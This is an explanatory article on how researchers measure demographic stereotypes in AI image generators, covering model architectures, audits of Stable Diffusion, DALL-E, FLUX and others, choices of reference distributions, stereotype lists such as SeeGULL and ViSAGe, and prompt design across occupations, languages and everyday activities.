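# Measuring stereotypes in AI-generated images and tracing them to their source

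## How image generators fill in what a prompt leaves out

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion and DALL-E brought these programs to a wide public in 2022. By September 2026 the leading commercial generators included OpenAI's GPT-Image 2.5 and Google's Nano Banana 2, and Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) found that neither was better at everything. Researchers have known since the first audits that the people in these pictures often fit stereotypes, which are generalised beliefs about what members of a group look like or do. Some of their work measures this tendency, and the rest tries to find which part of the generator produces it.

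The prompt "a photo of the face of a software developer" is neutral for gender, age and race because it specifies none of them. But the image has to show a face of some age, with some skin colour, and with or without a beard. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, gave this prompt to Stable Diffusion and pointed out that a generator must infer every property the prompt omits, and that the result follows norms in the training data and the training process. Whether the face has a beard depends on a long calculation with several separate parts, any of which could change the result.

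### From noise to a picture

Most of the generators that researchers have audited are diffusion models, which learn by repairing damaged pictures. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, developed the version behind Stable Diffusion. An encoder first compresses each training image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent $z$; with a compression factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels shrinks to a grid of 64 by 64. The training program then mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into the latent, in an amount that depends on a step number $t$. A denoising network has to estimate that noise from the damaged latent $z_t$, the step number and the caption $y$. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error:

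$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau_\theta(y))\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate, and $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the list of vectors, roughly one per word, that a text encoder produces from the caption $y$.

Suppose four in five training photos with captions like "software developer" show men. When heavy noise hides the face, the estimate with the lowest average error depends on what such photos usually contain. The model is trained to match the distribution of images given the caption, so an ideal model would draw men about four times in five. When a real model's images are more skewed than comparable training images, which researchers call bias amplification, the data alone do not explain the difference.

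Generation runs the process from the other end:

1. The text encoder converts the prompt into vectors.
2. A random seed, which is just a number, fixes a grid of pure noise.
3. The denoising network estimates the noise, the program removes a part of it, and the two repeat this for some dozens of steps.
4. A decoder expands the clean latent into pixels.

With the model and its settings fixed, the prompt and the seed determine the picture. Changing the seed produces a different developer, so a single picture of a male developer is weak evidence of a stereotype. Any stereotype would show up in the shares of male and female developers across many seeds.

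### Two ways of reading the prompt

The prompt influences the picture through attention, an operation that updates each element of a sequence with information from other elements. The network computes query, key and value vectors and scores every query against every key. It then turns each query's scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to average the values: $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors.

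In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent in stages and then enlarges it again. Its cross-attention layers take queries from the image and keys and values from the prompt, so a region where a face is forming can draw heavily on the vector for "developer". Information passes only from the prompt to the image, so the prompt's vectors stay as the text encoder produced them.

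Diffusion transformers changed this. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, describes a model that cuts the latent into patches of 2 by 2, turns each patch into a token (one vector in a sequence) and joins the image tokens to the text tokens. The two kinds of token have separate weights, but a single attention operation covers both. The vector for "developer" now picks up information from the partly generated face and feeds it back in the next layer. The prompt also affects the image through a single summary vector, which adjusts the layers directly, together with the step number.

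Stereotypes can be harder to trace in a diffusion transformer than in a U-Net. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *FAIRFLOW* that many methods for U-Nets depend on the narrow middle or on separate cross-attention layers, and a diffusion transformer has neither. Diffusion transformers also differ in how they are organised. FLUX.1-dev, for example, begins with separate text and image streams and merges them in its later layers.

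### Pictures made of tokens

A unified multimodal model both reads and produces text and images, and many such models use the same method as language models. A tokenizer replaces an image with a string of codes from a fixed set, much as a sentence is a string of words. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes the tokenizer as defining the "visual language" that the model must learn. A transformer then predicts each code from the prompt and the codes already generated, and a decoder turns the full string into pixels. In the notation of *ReasonUni* (2026), one network supplies both $p_\theta(T \mid V)$, text given an image, and $p_\theta(V \mid T)$, an image given text. Here, chance typically enters through a random draw at each prediction. If the early codes give the developer a beard, the later codes have to be consistent with it.

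OpenAI (2025) describes DALL-E as a diffusion model and GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each piece of an image from the pieces before it. However, the original DALL-E, released in 2021, also predicted image tokens this way, and DALL-E 2 switched to diffusion.

"Unified" models vary considerably in design. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) classifies Chameleon and Janus as working purely by predicting tokens, and BAGEL as sending text and images through one transformer but producing the image by diffusion. Qwen-Image is less tightly integrated: a vision-language model processes the prompt and passes its internal vectors to a separate diffusion transformer.

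A decoder could also contribute associations of its own if it receives the prompt along with the image tokens, as X-Omni's does. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) presents UniAR, a model whose decoder never receives the prompt, so the part that predicts tokens determines content and layout.

### CLIP, a component and a measuring tool

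Stable Diffusion's first text encoder came from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs (32,768 in their runs) and computes the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, for all $N \times N$ combinations of image and text. It then adjusts both encoders so that the $N$ true pairs score high and the $N^2-N$ false ones score low. After this, CLIP can sort photos without further training. For example, it can label a photo "a man" or "a woman" by comparing the photo's vector with the vector for each phrase and choosing the closer one.

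This procedure does not separate what a word means from what tends to appear beside it. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on portraits of members of the US Congress, and it applied "executive" and "doctor" more often to men and words about hair more often to women. When they lowered the threshold for accepting a label to 0.5%, CLIP also applied "nanny" and "housekeeper" to women and "prisoner" and "mobster" to men.

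*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) lists CLIP as the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and OpenCLIP, an open re-creation of CLIP, as the text encoder of versions 2.0 and 2.1. Researchers also use CLIP's image encoder to label the generated images. If CLIP associates software development with men, that association may therefore affect both the image and its label.

### Tools for looking inside

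When a network runs, each layer computes numbers called activations, which vary with the prompt and seed, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training. A linear probe is one of the simplest ways to read activations. It is a classifier that researchers fit to predict a label, such as perceived gender (the gender an observer or a classifier assigns to the depicted person), from a weighted sum of the activations. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains the information, but later layers may not use it. *SCALEX* (2025) takes a related approach without a trained classifier, checking whether the U-Net's internal representation of "a doctor" is closer to that of "male" or "female".

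Activation patching tests whether an image generator uses the information in a given layer. Chen and colleagues run a diffusion transformer on two prompts with the same seed, copy one layer's output from the second run into the first, and measure how close the resulting image comes to the one from the second run. A large shift means that the image depends on something the layer carries.

Single activations seldom correspond to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that represents them as a few active features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has a readable meaning. Using such features from a diffusion model, *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that perceived gender depended on multiple features, including "short hair" and "mustache". "Side pose" was associated with both gender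 and age because it often appeared with older men.

Steering changes a model's activations while it generates an image, either by adding a direction (such as one for "woman") or by scaling a feature up or down. If adding the "woman" direction changes the gender of the developers in the pictures, that direction can control the attribute, but something else may have caused the original skew.

### The audits of 2022 and 2023

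The early audits generated images from prompts and counted the results, using almost none of these tools. *DALL-Eval* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022) combined 83 professions with "a man", "a woman" and "a person", added the three phrases on their own to make 252 prompts, and generated nine images for each. Its extended 2023 version compared minDALL-E, a public imitation of the original DALL-E, with two diffusion models, Karlo and Stable Diffusion 1.4. A model that answers questions about images labelled perceived gender. All three generators produced more men than women overall. In Stable Diffusion's output, all nine images for "engineer" showed men and all nine for "library assistant" showed women.

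Cho and colleagues summarized this with a parity score, where 0 means equal shares and 0.5 means one gender only. MinDALL-E scored 0.20, Karlo 0.35 and Stable Diffusion 0.36. But they used only nine images per profession, and a generator that picked genders by coin toss would average about 0.14 on samples of that size. The evidence of gender imbalance is therefore strong for the diffusion models and weaker for minDALL-E. Nearly all the people pictured had skin tones on the two middle steps of a ten-step scale, whatever the profession, so the range was narrow but did not show a stereotype about jobs.

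Bianchi and colleagues found a gap between the racial makeup of an occupation in generated images and in the real workforce. They generated 100 faces for each of ten occupations with Stable Diffusion and labelled each face by its nearest match, in CLIP's vector space, among average vectors for white, Black and Asian faces. Of the software developers, 99% were labelled white, against 56% of real ones in the United States. Every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant came out female. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the 56% is based on how workers describe themselves and the 99% on a forced choice among three categories by a model with associations of its own. But the random samples they printed show almost only pale, masculine faces for the developers, so labelling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

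Their other tests went beyond occupations. Adding "white" to the prompt "a poor person" still produced mostly dark-skinned faces. The defaults also extended to objects. In 99% of cases, images for a plain "front door" were closer to those for a North American door than to those for an Asian or African one.

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, in *Stable Bias* (2023), objected to assigning a gender or an ethnicity to people who do not exist. They therefore generated 2,040 portraits from prompts that named both, sorted these into 24 clusters by visual similarity, and recorded which clusters the images for 146 professions fell into. In the middle fifth of professions by share of women, women make up 47% of US workers. For these professions, 32% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 23% from version 2 and 6% from DALL-E 2 fell into clusters where most of the prompts used the word "woman".

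That last figure seems at odds with the findings of Bianchi and colleagues, who saw a range of skin tones and of masculine and feminine features in DALL-E's occupation images and credited OpenAI's safeguards. Luccioni and colleagues' count is stronger evidence because it covered thousands of images, whereas Bianchi and colleagues looked at a first page of results. But Luccioni and colleagues could reach DALL-E 2 only through OpenAI's interface, and could not tell whether the company altered their prompts or whether they got the same model on different days. The audits' findings apply to particular systems at particular dates. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) extended the subjects to personality traits and everyday situations, again using DALL-E 2 and the first Stable Diffusion.

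### Where a stereotype could arise

None of these counts shows which part of the system is responsible. Luccioni and colleagues call text-to-image generators "systems" instead of models because many components contribute to the final image and are hard to disentangle.

Training data are an obvious possible source of stereotypes, but filtering them can make bias worse. Luccioni and colleagues report that when the makers of DALL-E 2 tried to filter out explicit images, the filtering contributed to bias amplification. There is also usually more than one data set involved. CLIP was trained on its own 400 million image-text pairs, and Stable Diffusion 3 keeps its text encoders frozen, so training the image network on different pictures doesn't change the associations those encoders already learned.

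A prompt rewriter, which edits the user's words before the generator receives them, can insert a gender or ethnicity the user never mentioned. In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make the people in DALL-E 2's images more diverse, and many outsiders suspected that it worked this way.

The text encoder may already place "software developer" closer to "man" than to "woman". *Stable Diffusion Exposed* compared neutral, feminine and masculine versions of the same captions and found the same trend in three versions of Stable Diffusion, which use two different encoders between them. It concluded that gender bias originates in the text embedding, the encoder's output. The comparison shows a difference at that stage but doesn't establish how much the image network adds.

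The image network could also default to the majority's appearance even if the text vectors were unbiased, because it learned from a skewed set of pictures, so Chen and colleagues treat it as a separate source. In a unified model that works purely by predicting tokens, the two sources are no longer distinct, because the same layers process the words "software developer" and produce the codes for the face.

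## Deciding what counts as a stereotype

A count of generated images means little without a reference distribution, the shares a researcher compares it with. Bianchi and colleagues found that 99% of the software developers in their images were white, compared with 56% in the workforce, an excess of 43 percentage points. If they had expected equal numbers of white, Black and Asian developers, the excess would have been about 66 points. By that standard, even a generator that matched the workforce exactly would show 23 points too many white developers.

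Any departure from the reference, in either direction, is a bias. A bias is a stereotype only if it is in the direction of a belief people hold about the group. Many audits measure only the bias and report it as a stereotype.

### Equal shares, real shares and training shares

Equal shares are the easiest standard to apply. They need no outside data and don't carry past hiring discrimination into new pictures. But Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues found in their survey of the field, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), that some audits adopt equal shares by default, without a well-justified target. The target also depends on how the researcher draws the categories. If they are white, Black and Asian, a third of the people should look Asian, but splitting "Asian" into East Asian and South Asian raises the target to half.

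Comparing images with real-world shares avoids that problem, because splitting a category doesn't change how many people are in it. Naik and Nushi (2023) compared generated images with labour statistics and search results in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*. Smith and colleagues report that only 8 of the study's 43 occupations came within 5% of the US workforce figures. The best argument for this standard is that people learn from pictures. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed what viewers believed about the make-up of real groups, so a set of images can mislead people much as a wrong statistic can.

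However, "a photo of a doctor" names no country, and the share of women among doctors varies between countries. There are no statistics for "a smiling person". Where discrimination has kept a group out of a job, a generator that matches the workforce will also leave that group out of its pictures.

Comparing a model's images with its training data shows only what the model itself added. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that drew about 10% women for "engineer" when women made up 25% of the training examples. This comparison helps trace a skew to its source, but it fails as a definition of a stereotype because a model that faithfully copied a heavily stereotyped data set would get a perfect score.

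In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) argue that no single target is correct and that researchers should declare the one they use. In their system, the user picks a target, and a language model looks up statistics for the prompt and gives sources and a confidence score. For "doctor" it returned 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. If it finds nothing reliable, the system uses equal shares of six skin types, about 16.7% each. A declared target may still be a poor one, but a reader who disagrees with it can substitute another and recompute the result.

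A target also needs a tolerance, because few generators will hit it exactly. Most of the work that Smith and colleagues surveyed measures the distance to an ideal without setting an acceptable distance.

### Starting from what people believe

None of these comparisons distinguishes a stereotype from any other skew. *SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two associations a model might learn about women, one with breast cancer and one with nursing. Both may be in the data, but only the association with nursing is a common stereotype. To identify which associations are stereotypes, a researcher needs evidence of what people believe.

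*SeeGULL* is a list of stereotypes about nationalities. Jha and colleagues began with 100 known examples, such as a nationality paired with an adjective, and had three language models produce more in the same form. This and a smaller exercise on US and Indian states produced 80,977 candidates. The team kept the most distinctive ones for each world region and showed each to three people living there. The raters judged whether the opinion was common in society, regardless of their own views. At least one rater recognised 7,750 of the nationality pairs as stereotypes, but all three agreed on only 1,171. The length of the list therefore depends heavily on how much agreement a researcher requires.

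*ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) turned this list into a test for images. Many stereotypes, such as a good sense of humour, can't be seen in a picture the way a sombrero can. Three annotators therefore went through the list's 1,994 attributes, and the team kept the 385 that all three considered visible. The team then generated 15 images for each of 135 nationalities with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Annotators saw each image beside the visible attributes listed for that nationality, mixed with an equal number of random visible attributes, and ticked the ones they could see in the image.

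If annotators see an attribute $n$ times beside a group's images and tick it $k$ times, its likelihood is $k/n$. The "stereotypical tendency" of a nationality is the average likelihood of its listed attributes divided by that of the random ones:

$$\theta_{id}=\frac{L(\text{stereo},id)}{L(\text{random},id)}$$

The ratio averaged about 3, but it was 27 for Nigerians. For some nationalities, including Swedes and Togolese, it had no finite value because annotators had ticked none of the random attributes. Each group had only 15 images, so the exact ratio for any one nationality is not very reliable.

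The team also tested how closely the model's default images resembled the stereotype. They generated images of "a Bangladeshi person", then of a poor one and a rich one, and compared the three sets with CLIP. All three looked much alike, whereas the default images of a "Swiss person" differed clearly from those of both a poor and a rich Swiss person. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the default images were closer to the images with a stereotypical attribute than to those with a non-stereotypical one.

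*ViSAGe* doesn't compare the images with real-world rates. *SeeGULL* lists dark skin as a stereotype of Sudanese people, so an ordinary picture of a Sudanese person raises the ratio. *ViSAGe* is good evidence that the generator reproduces associations people recognise, but it can't show whether the images exaggerate them.

### Only the excess counts

Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, combine a list of candidate stereotypes with real-world rates. OASIS is a set of tools that also measures how varied the images are and when an attribute appears during generation. Its stereotype score for an attribute $A$, in a set of images $D$ of a group or occupation $C$, is

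$$\Psi(A\mid D,C)=\max\bigl(0,\;P(A\mid D,C)-P^*(A\mid C)\bigr)$$

where $P$ is the attribute's rate in the images and $P^*$ its rate in the real world. An excess counts in full and a shortfall counts as zero. The definition also includes a margin $\zeta$, which the excess has to reach before the images count as stereotyped, though the published results list the scores without applying one.

The paper gives the example of a generator that draws mostly female doctors. Suppose that 60% of a country's doctors are men, but only 20% of the doctors in the generated images are. By an equal-shares test, the images are 30 points from balance, which many audits report as a gender stereotype. But the common belief is that doctors are men, and these images contradict it. The score for "man" is $\max(0,\,20-60)=0$. The images are biased because they misrepresent the profession by 40 points, but they don't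 repeat the stereotype.

But the formula doesn't determine the direction of the stereotype. The result is right only because someone knew which belief about doctors to list. If a researcher had entered "woman" as the candidate attribute, the same images would have scored 40.

Dehdashtian and colleagues generated 2,000 images per nationality with each of three models and used CLIP to label the images. The table gives some of their results in percent, with the stereotype score in brackets.

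| Nationality and attribute | Real rate used | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian, turban | 0.2 | 38.2 (38) | 69 (68.8) | 27.3 (27.1) |
| Iranian, beard | 34 | 83.5 (49.5) | 99.7 (65.7) | 96.6 (62.6) |
| Indian, man | 51 | 31.6 (0) | 78.1 (27.1) | 78.5 (27.5) |
| Indian, tilak or bindi | 50 | 86.7 (36.7) | 59.3 (9.3) | 61.7 (11.7) |
| Mexican, mustache | 25 | 84.7 (59.7) | 34.1 (9.1) | 77.8 (52.8) |
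| Mexican, sombrero | 50 | 58.6 (8.6) | 17.6 (0) | 56.6 (6.6) |
| Mexican, embroidered clothing | 50 | 94.2 (44.2) | 45.9 (0) | 82.6 (32.6) |

Turbans are a clear example of why stereotypes should be measured against real-world rates. Stable Diffusion 3 puts a turban on 69% of the Iranians it draws, while 0.2% of Iranians wear one, which gives a score of 68.8. An equal-shares test would use a baseline of 50%, so the excess would be only 19 points, and the other two models would count as drawing too few turbans.

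FLUX.1's images of Indians are a real case similar to the female doctors example. Only 31.6% show men, so "man" scores zero even though the images are clearly skewed. But when prompted for an Indian doctor, the same model drew only men. Stable Diffusion 3 drew men in 78% of images for "doctor", 98% for an Indian doctor and 100% for an Iranian one. These are shares, not stereotype scores, because the paper doesn't give the actual percentage of doctors who are men in either country. They still show that a model can look fairly balanced when the prompt names only an occupation and lose that balance when the prompt adds a nationality.

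### Where the real rates come from

Stable Diffusion 3 puts a sombrero on 17.6% of the Mexicans it depicts, yet it scores zero for this stereotype because the table uses 50% as the real rate. That rate is implausibly high.

Dehdashtian and colleagues explain in the paper's appendix that they take rates from censuses and online statistics where they can. Where precise figures are hard to find, as with traditional clothing, they treat the attribute as a choice and assign it a 50% chance. Seven of the fifteen rates in their table are 50%. Six of these are for clothing or ornament, and the other is the share of men among Iranians. They make the same assumption for mustaches among Mexicans, taking half of the male share of the population, or about 25%. The appendix gives no source for the figures that 0.2% of Iranians wear turbans, 34% have beards and 40% are old.

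Guessing a reference rate of 50% applies the equal-shares standard, which the paper rejects for turbans, to the kind of attribute where it works worst. *Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) defines stereotyping as assigning to all members of a group features that only a few share, but a 50% reference rate assumes that the feature is common.

Some of the results hold despite this. If the true rate for turbans were 5% instead of 0.2%, Stable Diffusion 3 would still score 64. The beard result also holds, but it partly measures the surplus of men in the images, which the paper already scores separately. If half of Iranians are male, a beard rate of 34% means that about 68% of men have one. A set of images with almost no women would then contain about 68% beards, 34 points above the overall rate, even if the men were typical. So roughly half of the 65.7 points come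 from the surplus of men.

Comparisons between nationalities are shakier. Dehdashtian and colleagues conclude that stereotypes are worse for nationalities with fewer Internet users, based on India (881.3 million), Mexico (96.8 million) and Iran (78.1 million). Three countries can't establish much of a trend, and the five scores listed for each nationality don't all fit it. For FLUX.1, they average about 32 for Mexicans and 31 for Iranians, even though Iran has fewer users. If the rate for sombreros were 0.2%, the same as for turbans, the Mexican average would rise to about 42. The paper also contains a small error in the score for Stable Diffusion 2's Mexican hats, which is listed as 22.3 but should be 27.3, given a share of 77.3% and a rate of 50%.

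There is a further mismatch between the method and the results. To get $P(A\mid D,C)$, the paper multiplies the probabilities for all the individual images $I_i$, where $a^+$ means that the attribute is present and $a^-$ that it is absent:

$$P(a^+\mid D,C)=\frac{\prod_i P(a^+\mid I_i,C)}{\prod_i P(a^+\mid I_i,C)+\prod_i P(a^-\mid I_i,C)}$$

With yes-or-no labels, every factor is 1 or 0. One image of an Iranian without a turban makes the first product zero, one image with a turban makes the second zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The formula also fails with graded probabilities. If each of 2,000 images had a 0.69 probability of showing a turban, it would return a number indistinguishable from 1. The 69% in the table must therefore be the number of images labelled "turban" divided by the total number of images. That is a sensible figure to report, but the formula as printed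 does not calculate it.

### Who writes the list

A benchmark can only measure the stereotypes on its list. Researchers who write the list themselves are limited to the beliefs they know, which is why Jha and colleagues used language models for *SeeGULL*. Dehdashtian and colleagues did the same for OASIS, asking ChatGPT for at least 15 potential stereotypes per nationality, but they didn't have people check the answers. For "a Tunisian person", ChatGPT listed a traditional hat, the chechia, and two traditional garments, and described its list as cultural elements and common depictions. That doesn't establish whether anyone believes that Tunisians typically wear chechias. Without a human check, the OASIS score measures an excess of things that a language model associates with a country.

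*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took its candidates from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of stereotypes that people wrote down to test language models. A language model converted the sentences into contrasts. For "fast and athletic", for example, a Black person was the stereotype and a white person the opposite. Twelve raters then judged a random 100 of the final selection, confirming the association as a real stereotype in 75.9% of judgments and rejecting it in 7.3%. These ratings are better evidence than a language model's output, but they leave a fair number of entries in doubt.

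Even a well-supported belief may not appear in generated images. Dai and colleagues extracted 4,705 candidate stereotypes, but only about a third shifted the images made by Qwen-Image, a diffusion transformer, towards the stereotype. They built their benchmark from 1,831 candidates that had this effect. For these, Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52% of images and its opposite in 5%. Because the candidates were chosen for their effect, these percentages do not estimate how often the model stereotypes people in general.

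Members of a group know stereotypes that outsiders miss. *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023) used open-ended surveys in India and recorded beliefs about combined identities, such as the belief that Muslim women are oppressed or that Brahmin women are beautiful. Lists with separate entries for religion, caste and gender leave these out. But members can also be unaware of what others think of them. In *SeeGULL*, none of the three raters living in India's region recognised "smell bad" as a stereotype of Indians, while all three raters in North America with roots in that region did. Conversely, two of the three raters in Japan's region recognised "greedy" as a stereotype of Japanese people, while none of those in North America did. A stereotype list for an image generator used worldwide therefore needs both kinds of rater.

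Some projects ask people to judge images of their own culture instead of checking the images against a list. *CulturalFrames* (2025) asks whether an image shows a stereotype, meaning a "narrow, over-generalized belief, or inaccurate view", and asks anyone who says yes to describe what is stereotypical about it. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), evaluators write down their expectations, then record which ones each image met and whether it reflects real life. Asking people can catch errors that no list would contain, such as the wrong food at a celebration. It is less suited to measuring overrepresentation, because a single image of a Mexican in a sombrero is plausible, and the problem is visible only when most of the other images of Mexicans include one too.

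### Accurate and still demeaning

In *ViSAGe*, about half of the images of Bangladeshis contained signs of poverty. If perfect reference rates showed that half of all Bangladeshis were poor, the OASIS score would be zero. A Bangladeshi user might still reasonably object to the images, because the prompt was for a person and didn't mention money.

Researchers who classify harms distinguish stereotyping from demeaning. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) describes stereotyping as oversimplified beliefs that reproduce harmful hierarchies, and demeaning as casting a group as lower in status and less deserving of respect. An image can do either without the other. The definition of stereotyping that *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) examines covers positive generalisations as well as negative ones, so showing French people as elegant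 too often counts even if nobody feels insulted. Conversely, *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) points out that showing people "accurately but unnecessarily" can trigger negative stereotypes and impair a user's judgment of the results.

*ViSAGe* tries to measure this second complaint by weighting the stereotypes in a group's images by how offensive they are. Raters in North America had scored how offensive it would be to apply each attribute to most members of a group, on a scale from −1 to 4. "Terrorist" got a 4 and "rich" a −1. By this measure, images of people from Africa, South America and South East Asia were more offensive than others. However, the raters judged only the words, not the images, so a respectful portrait of a poor man gets the same weight as a degrading one.

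Images that violate a stereotype can also feel harmful. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed people image search errors that reinforced a gender stereotype, violated one or did neither. The reinforcing errors felt more harmful, especially to women, although they barely changed anyone's beliefs or behaviour. But some violations felt more harmful to men, possibly because men saw these errors as a threat to their masculinity. OASIS would correctly score such a violation as zero for stereotyping, but some people may still find the image harmful.

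## Choosing the prompts, and what each kind has revealed

The wording of the prompts limits what an audit can find. A neutral prompt such as "a nurse" shows whom a generator draws by default. A prompt that specifies gender, such as "a male nurse", shows whether the generator draws the person requested and what else changes in the picture, but it can't measure the default. Researchers have written prompts by hand, taken them from labour statistics and lecture topics, and found them with search programs.

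### Occupations in a fixed sentence

Most audits put occupations into a template such as "a photo of a ...". Because only the occupation changes, any consistent difference between the images of nurses and those of engineers comes from the occupation. Labour statistics provide a reference distribution for comparison.

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images using 20 occupations, five prompt templates and four versions of Stable Diffusion. A face classifier labelled 76% of the people as men. The share was 77% in versions 1.5 and 2.1, 81% in the larger SDXL and 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so the newer versions were not steadily fairer. Women have historically dominated half of the occupations, but the classifier labelled 58% of the people in those images as men. Women make up 82% of US social workers but only about 20% of those that SDXL drew. Gupta and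 Brown's score counts any departure from equal shares as stereotyping, but the social worker images contradict the common belief that social workers are women and look more like a general default to men.

The template can also affect the result. Gupta and Brown's templates ranged from "a headshot of a ..." to "a person working as a ...", and the share of men had a standard deviation across templates of 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3 points in version 3. With 20 images per template, chance alone could account for about 9 points, so the effect is doubtful in the older model and clearer in the newer one. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) found that Midjourney, a commercial generator, drew men in 82% of images across 67 occupations when the prompt named the job and 66% when it described the role.

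A template can also include a request for diversity. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested five occupations on five generators, with ten images for a plain prompt and ten for one that asked for diversity. The table gives the results for software engineers, in percent.

| Generator | Women, plain prompt | Women, diversity prompt | Asian / Black / white, plain prompt | Asian / Black / white, diversity prompt |
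|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | 60 | 100 | 90 / 10 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 0 | 90 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 70 / 20 / 10 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0 | 43 | 30 / 0 / 70 | 33 / 33 / 33 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0 | 30 | 20 / 50 / 30 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Grok-2 Image (xAI) | 0 | 100 | 10 / 0 / 90 | 60 / 40 / 0 |

Asking for diversity often replaced one uniform set of people with another. SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, drew only white teachers for the plain prompt and only Asian teachers for the diversity prompt. Grok-2 drew no female CEOs for the plain prompt and only female CEOs for the diversity prompt. One likely reason is that a picture of one person can't be diverse. The generator can follow the instruction each time by drawing someone outside its default, and ten such pictures may all look alike. DALL-E 3 drew mostly Asian people even for the plain prompts, possibly because of hidden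 prompt rewriting. Each figure comes from ten images or fewer, so only the complete reversals are convincing.

### The same occupations in other languages

"Doctor" is gender-neutral in English, but a German translator must choose between "Doktor", which is both the masculine form and the default, and the feminine "Doktorin". Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, built a benchmark called MAGBIG to study this problem. It has 3,630 prompts in nine languages, covering 150 occupations and 20 adjectives, and native speakers reviewed the translations. The team generated 100 images per prompt with each of five open models. Using the same seed for "doctor" and "Doktor", one of the models, MultiFusion, produced portraits that were nearly identical except for perceived gender.

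Grammar doesn't explain the overall pattern, however. The models also produced skewed images in Chinese and Korean, which have no grammatical gender. MultiFusion's skew was much larger in Spanish than in French, although both languages have gendered nouns.

Describing the work instead of naming the job reduced the gender skew on average, as it did in Midjourney. But the descriptions also changed the composition of the images, producing fewer close-up portraits and more scenes of people at work. Friedrich and colleagues also tried the German "gender star", as in "Jurist\*in" for a lawyer of any gender. The model splits this word into a masculine stem, a star and a feminine ending. In their examples, using the gender star changed some male figures to female but usually not the reverse.

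A balanced result can also mean that the model didn't understand the prompt. In languages that a model didn't officially support, the gender split was close to even, but the pictures often had little to do with the occupation. Getting 100 visible faces sometimes took thousands of attempts.

### Activities, places and objects

Gender stereotypes also concern everyday activities and places, such as cooking, driving and casinos. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, wrote 3,217 neutral prompts about everyday life. The 1,405 activities came from US crowdworkers' descriptions of what they had recently done. The other prompts covered 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations from US labour statistics. Five open models, two from the FLUX family and three versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, each generated 200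 images per prompt.

The models drew women in about 88% of images of baby care, 85% of crafting and 83% of shopping. Women appeared in only 3% of images of lawn mowing, 8% of car maintenance, 9% of gaming and 13% of watching television. Prompts about places produced images heavily skewed towards men, even though many of the places, unlike a job or a hobby, have no obvious link to gender. Replacing "a person" with "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague" made no significant difference.

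Girrbach and colleagues don't compare these percentages with a reference distribution, but they cite research on some of the activities. Mowing the lawn is typically a man's chore, so a low share of women is partly accurate. The belief that gamers are mostly men is more stereotype than fact, so the 9% for gaming is stronger evidence of stereotyping than the 3% for mowing.

Everyday prompts are also harder to control than occupations. The team discarded images with no recognisable person and images that showed both men and women. If a model had fewer than 100 usable images left for a prompt, the team dropped that prompt for that model. After this filtering, 94% of the occupation images remained, but only 62% of the activity images. The results describe only images showing a single gender, so they exclude scenes such as a birthday party with both men and women.

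### Asking for the opposite

Neutral prompts show a generator's default but not how hard that default is to override. Qwen-Image draws a man for "a mover helping with relocation". When Dai and colleagues asked for "a woman mover", it still drew a man in every image they sampled.

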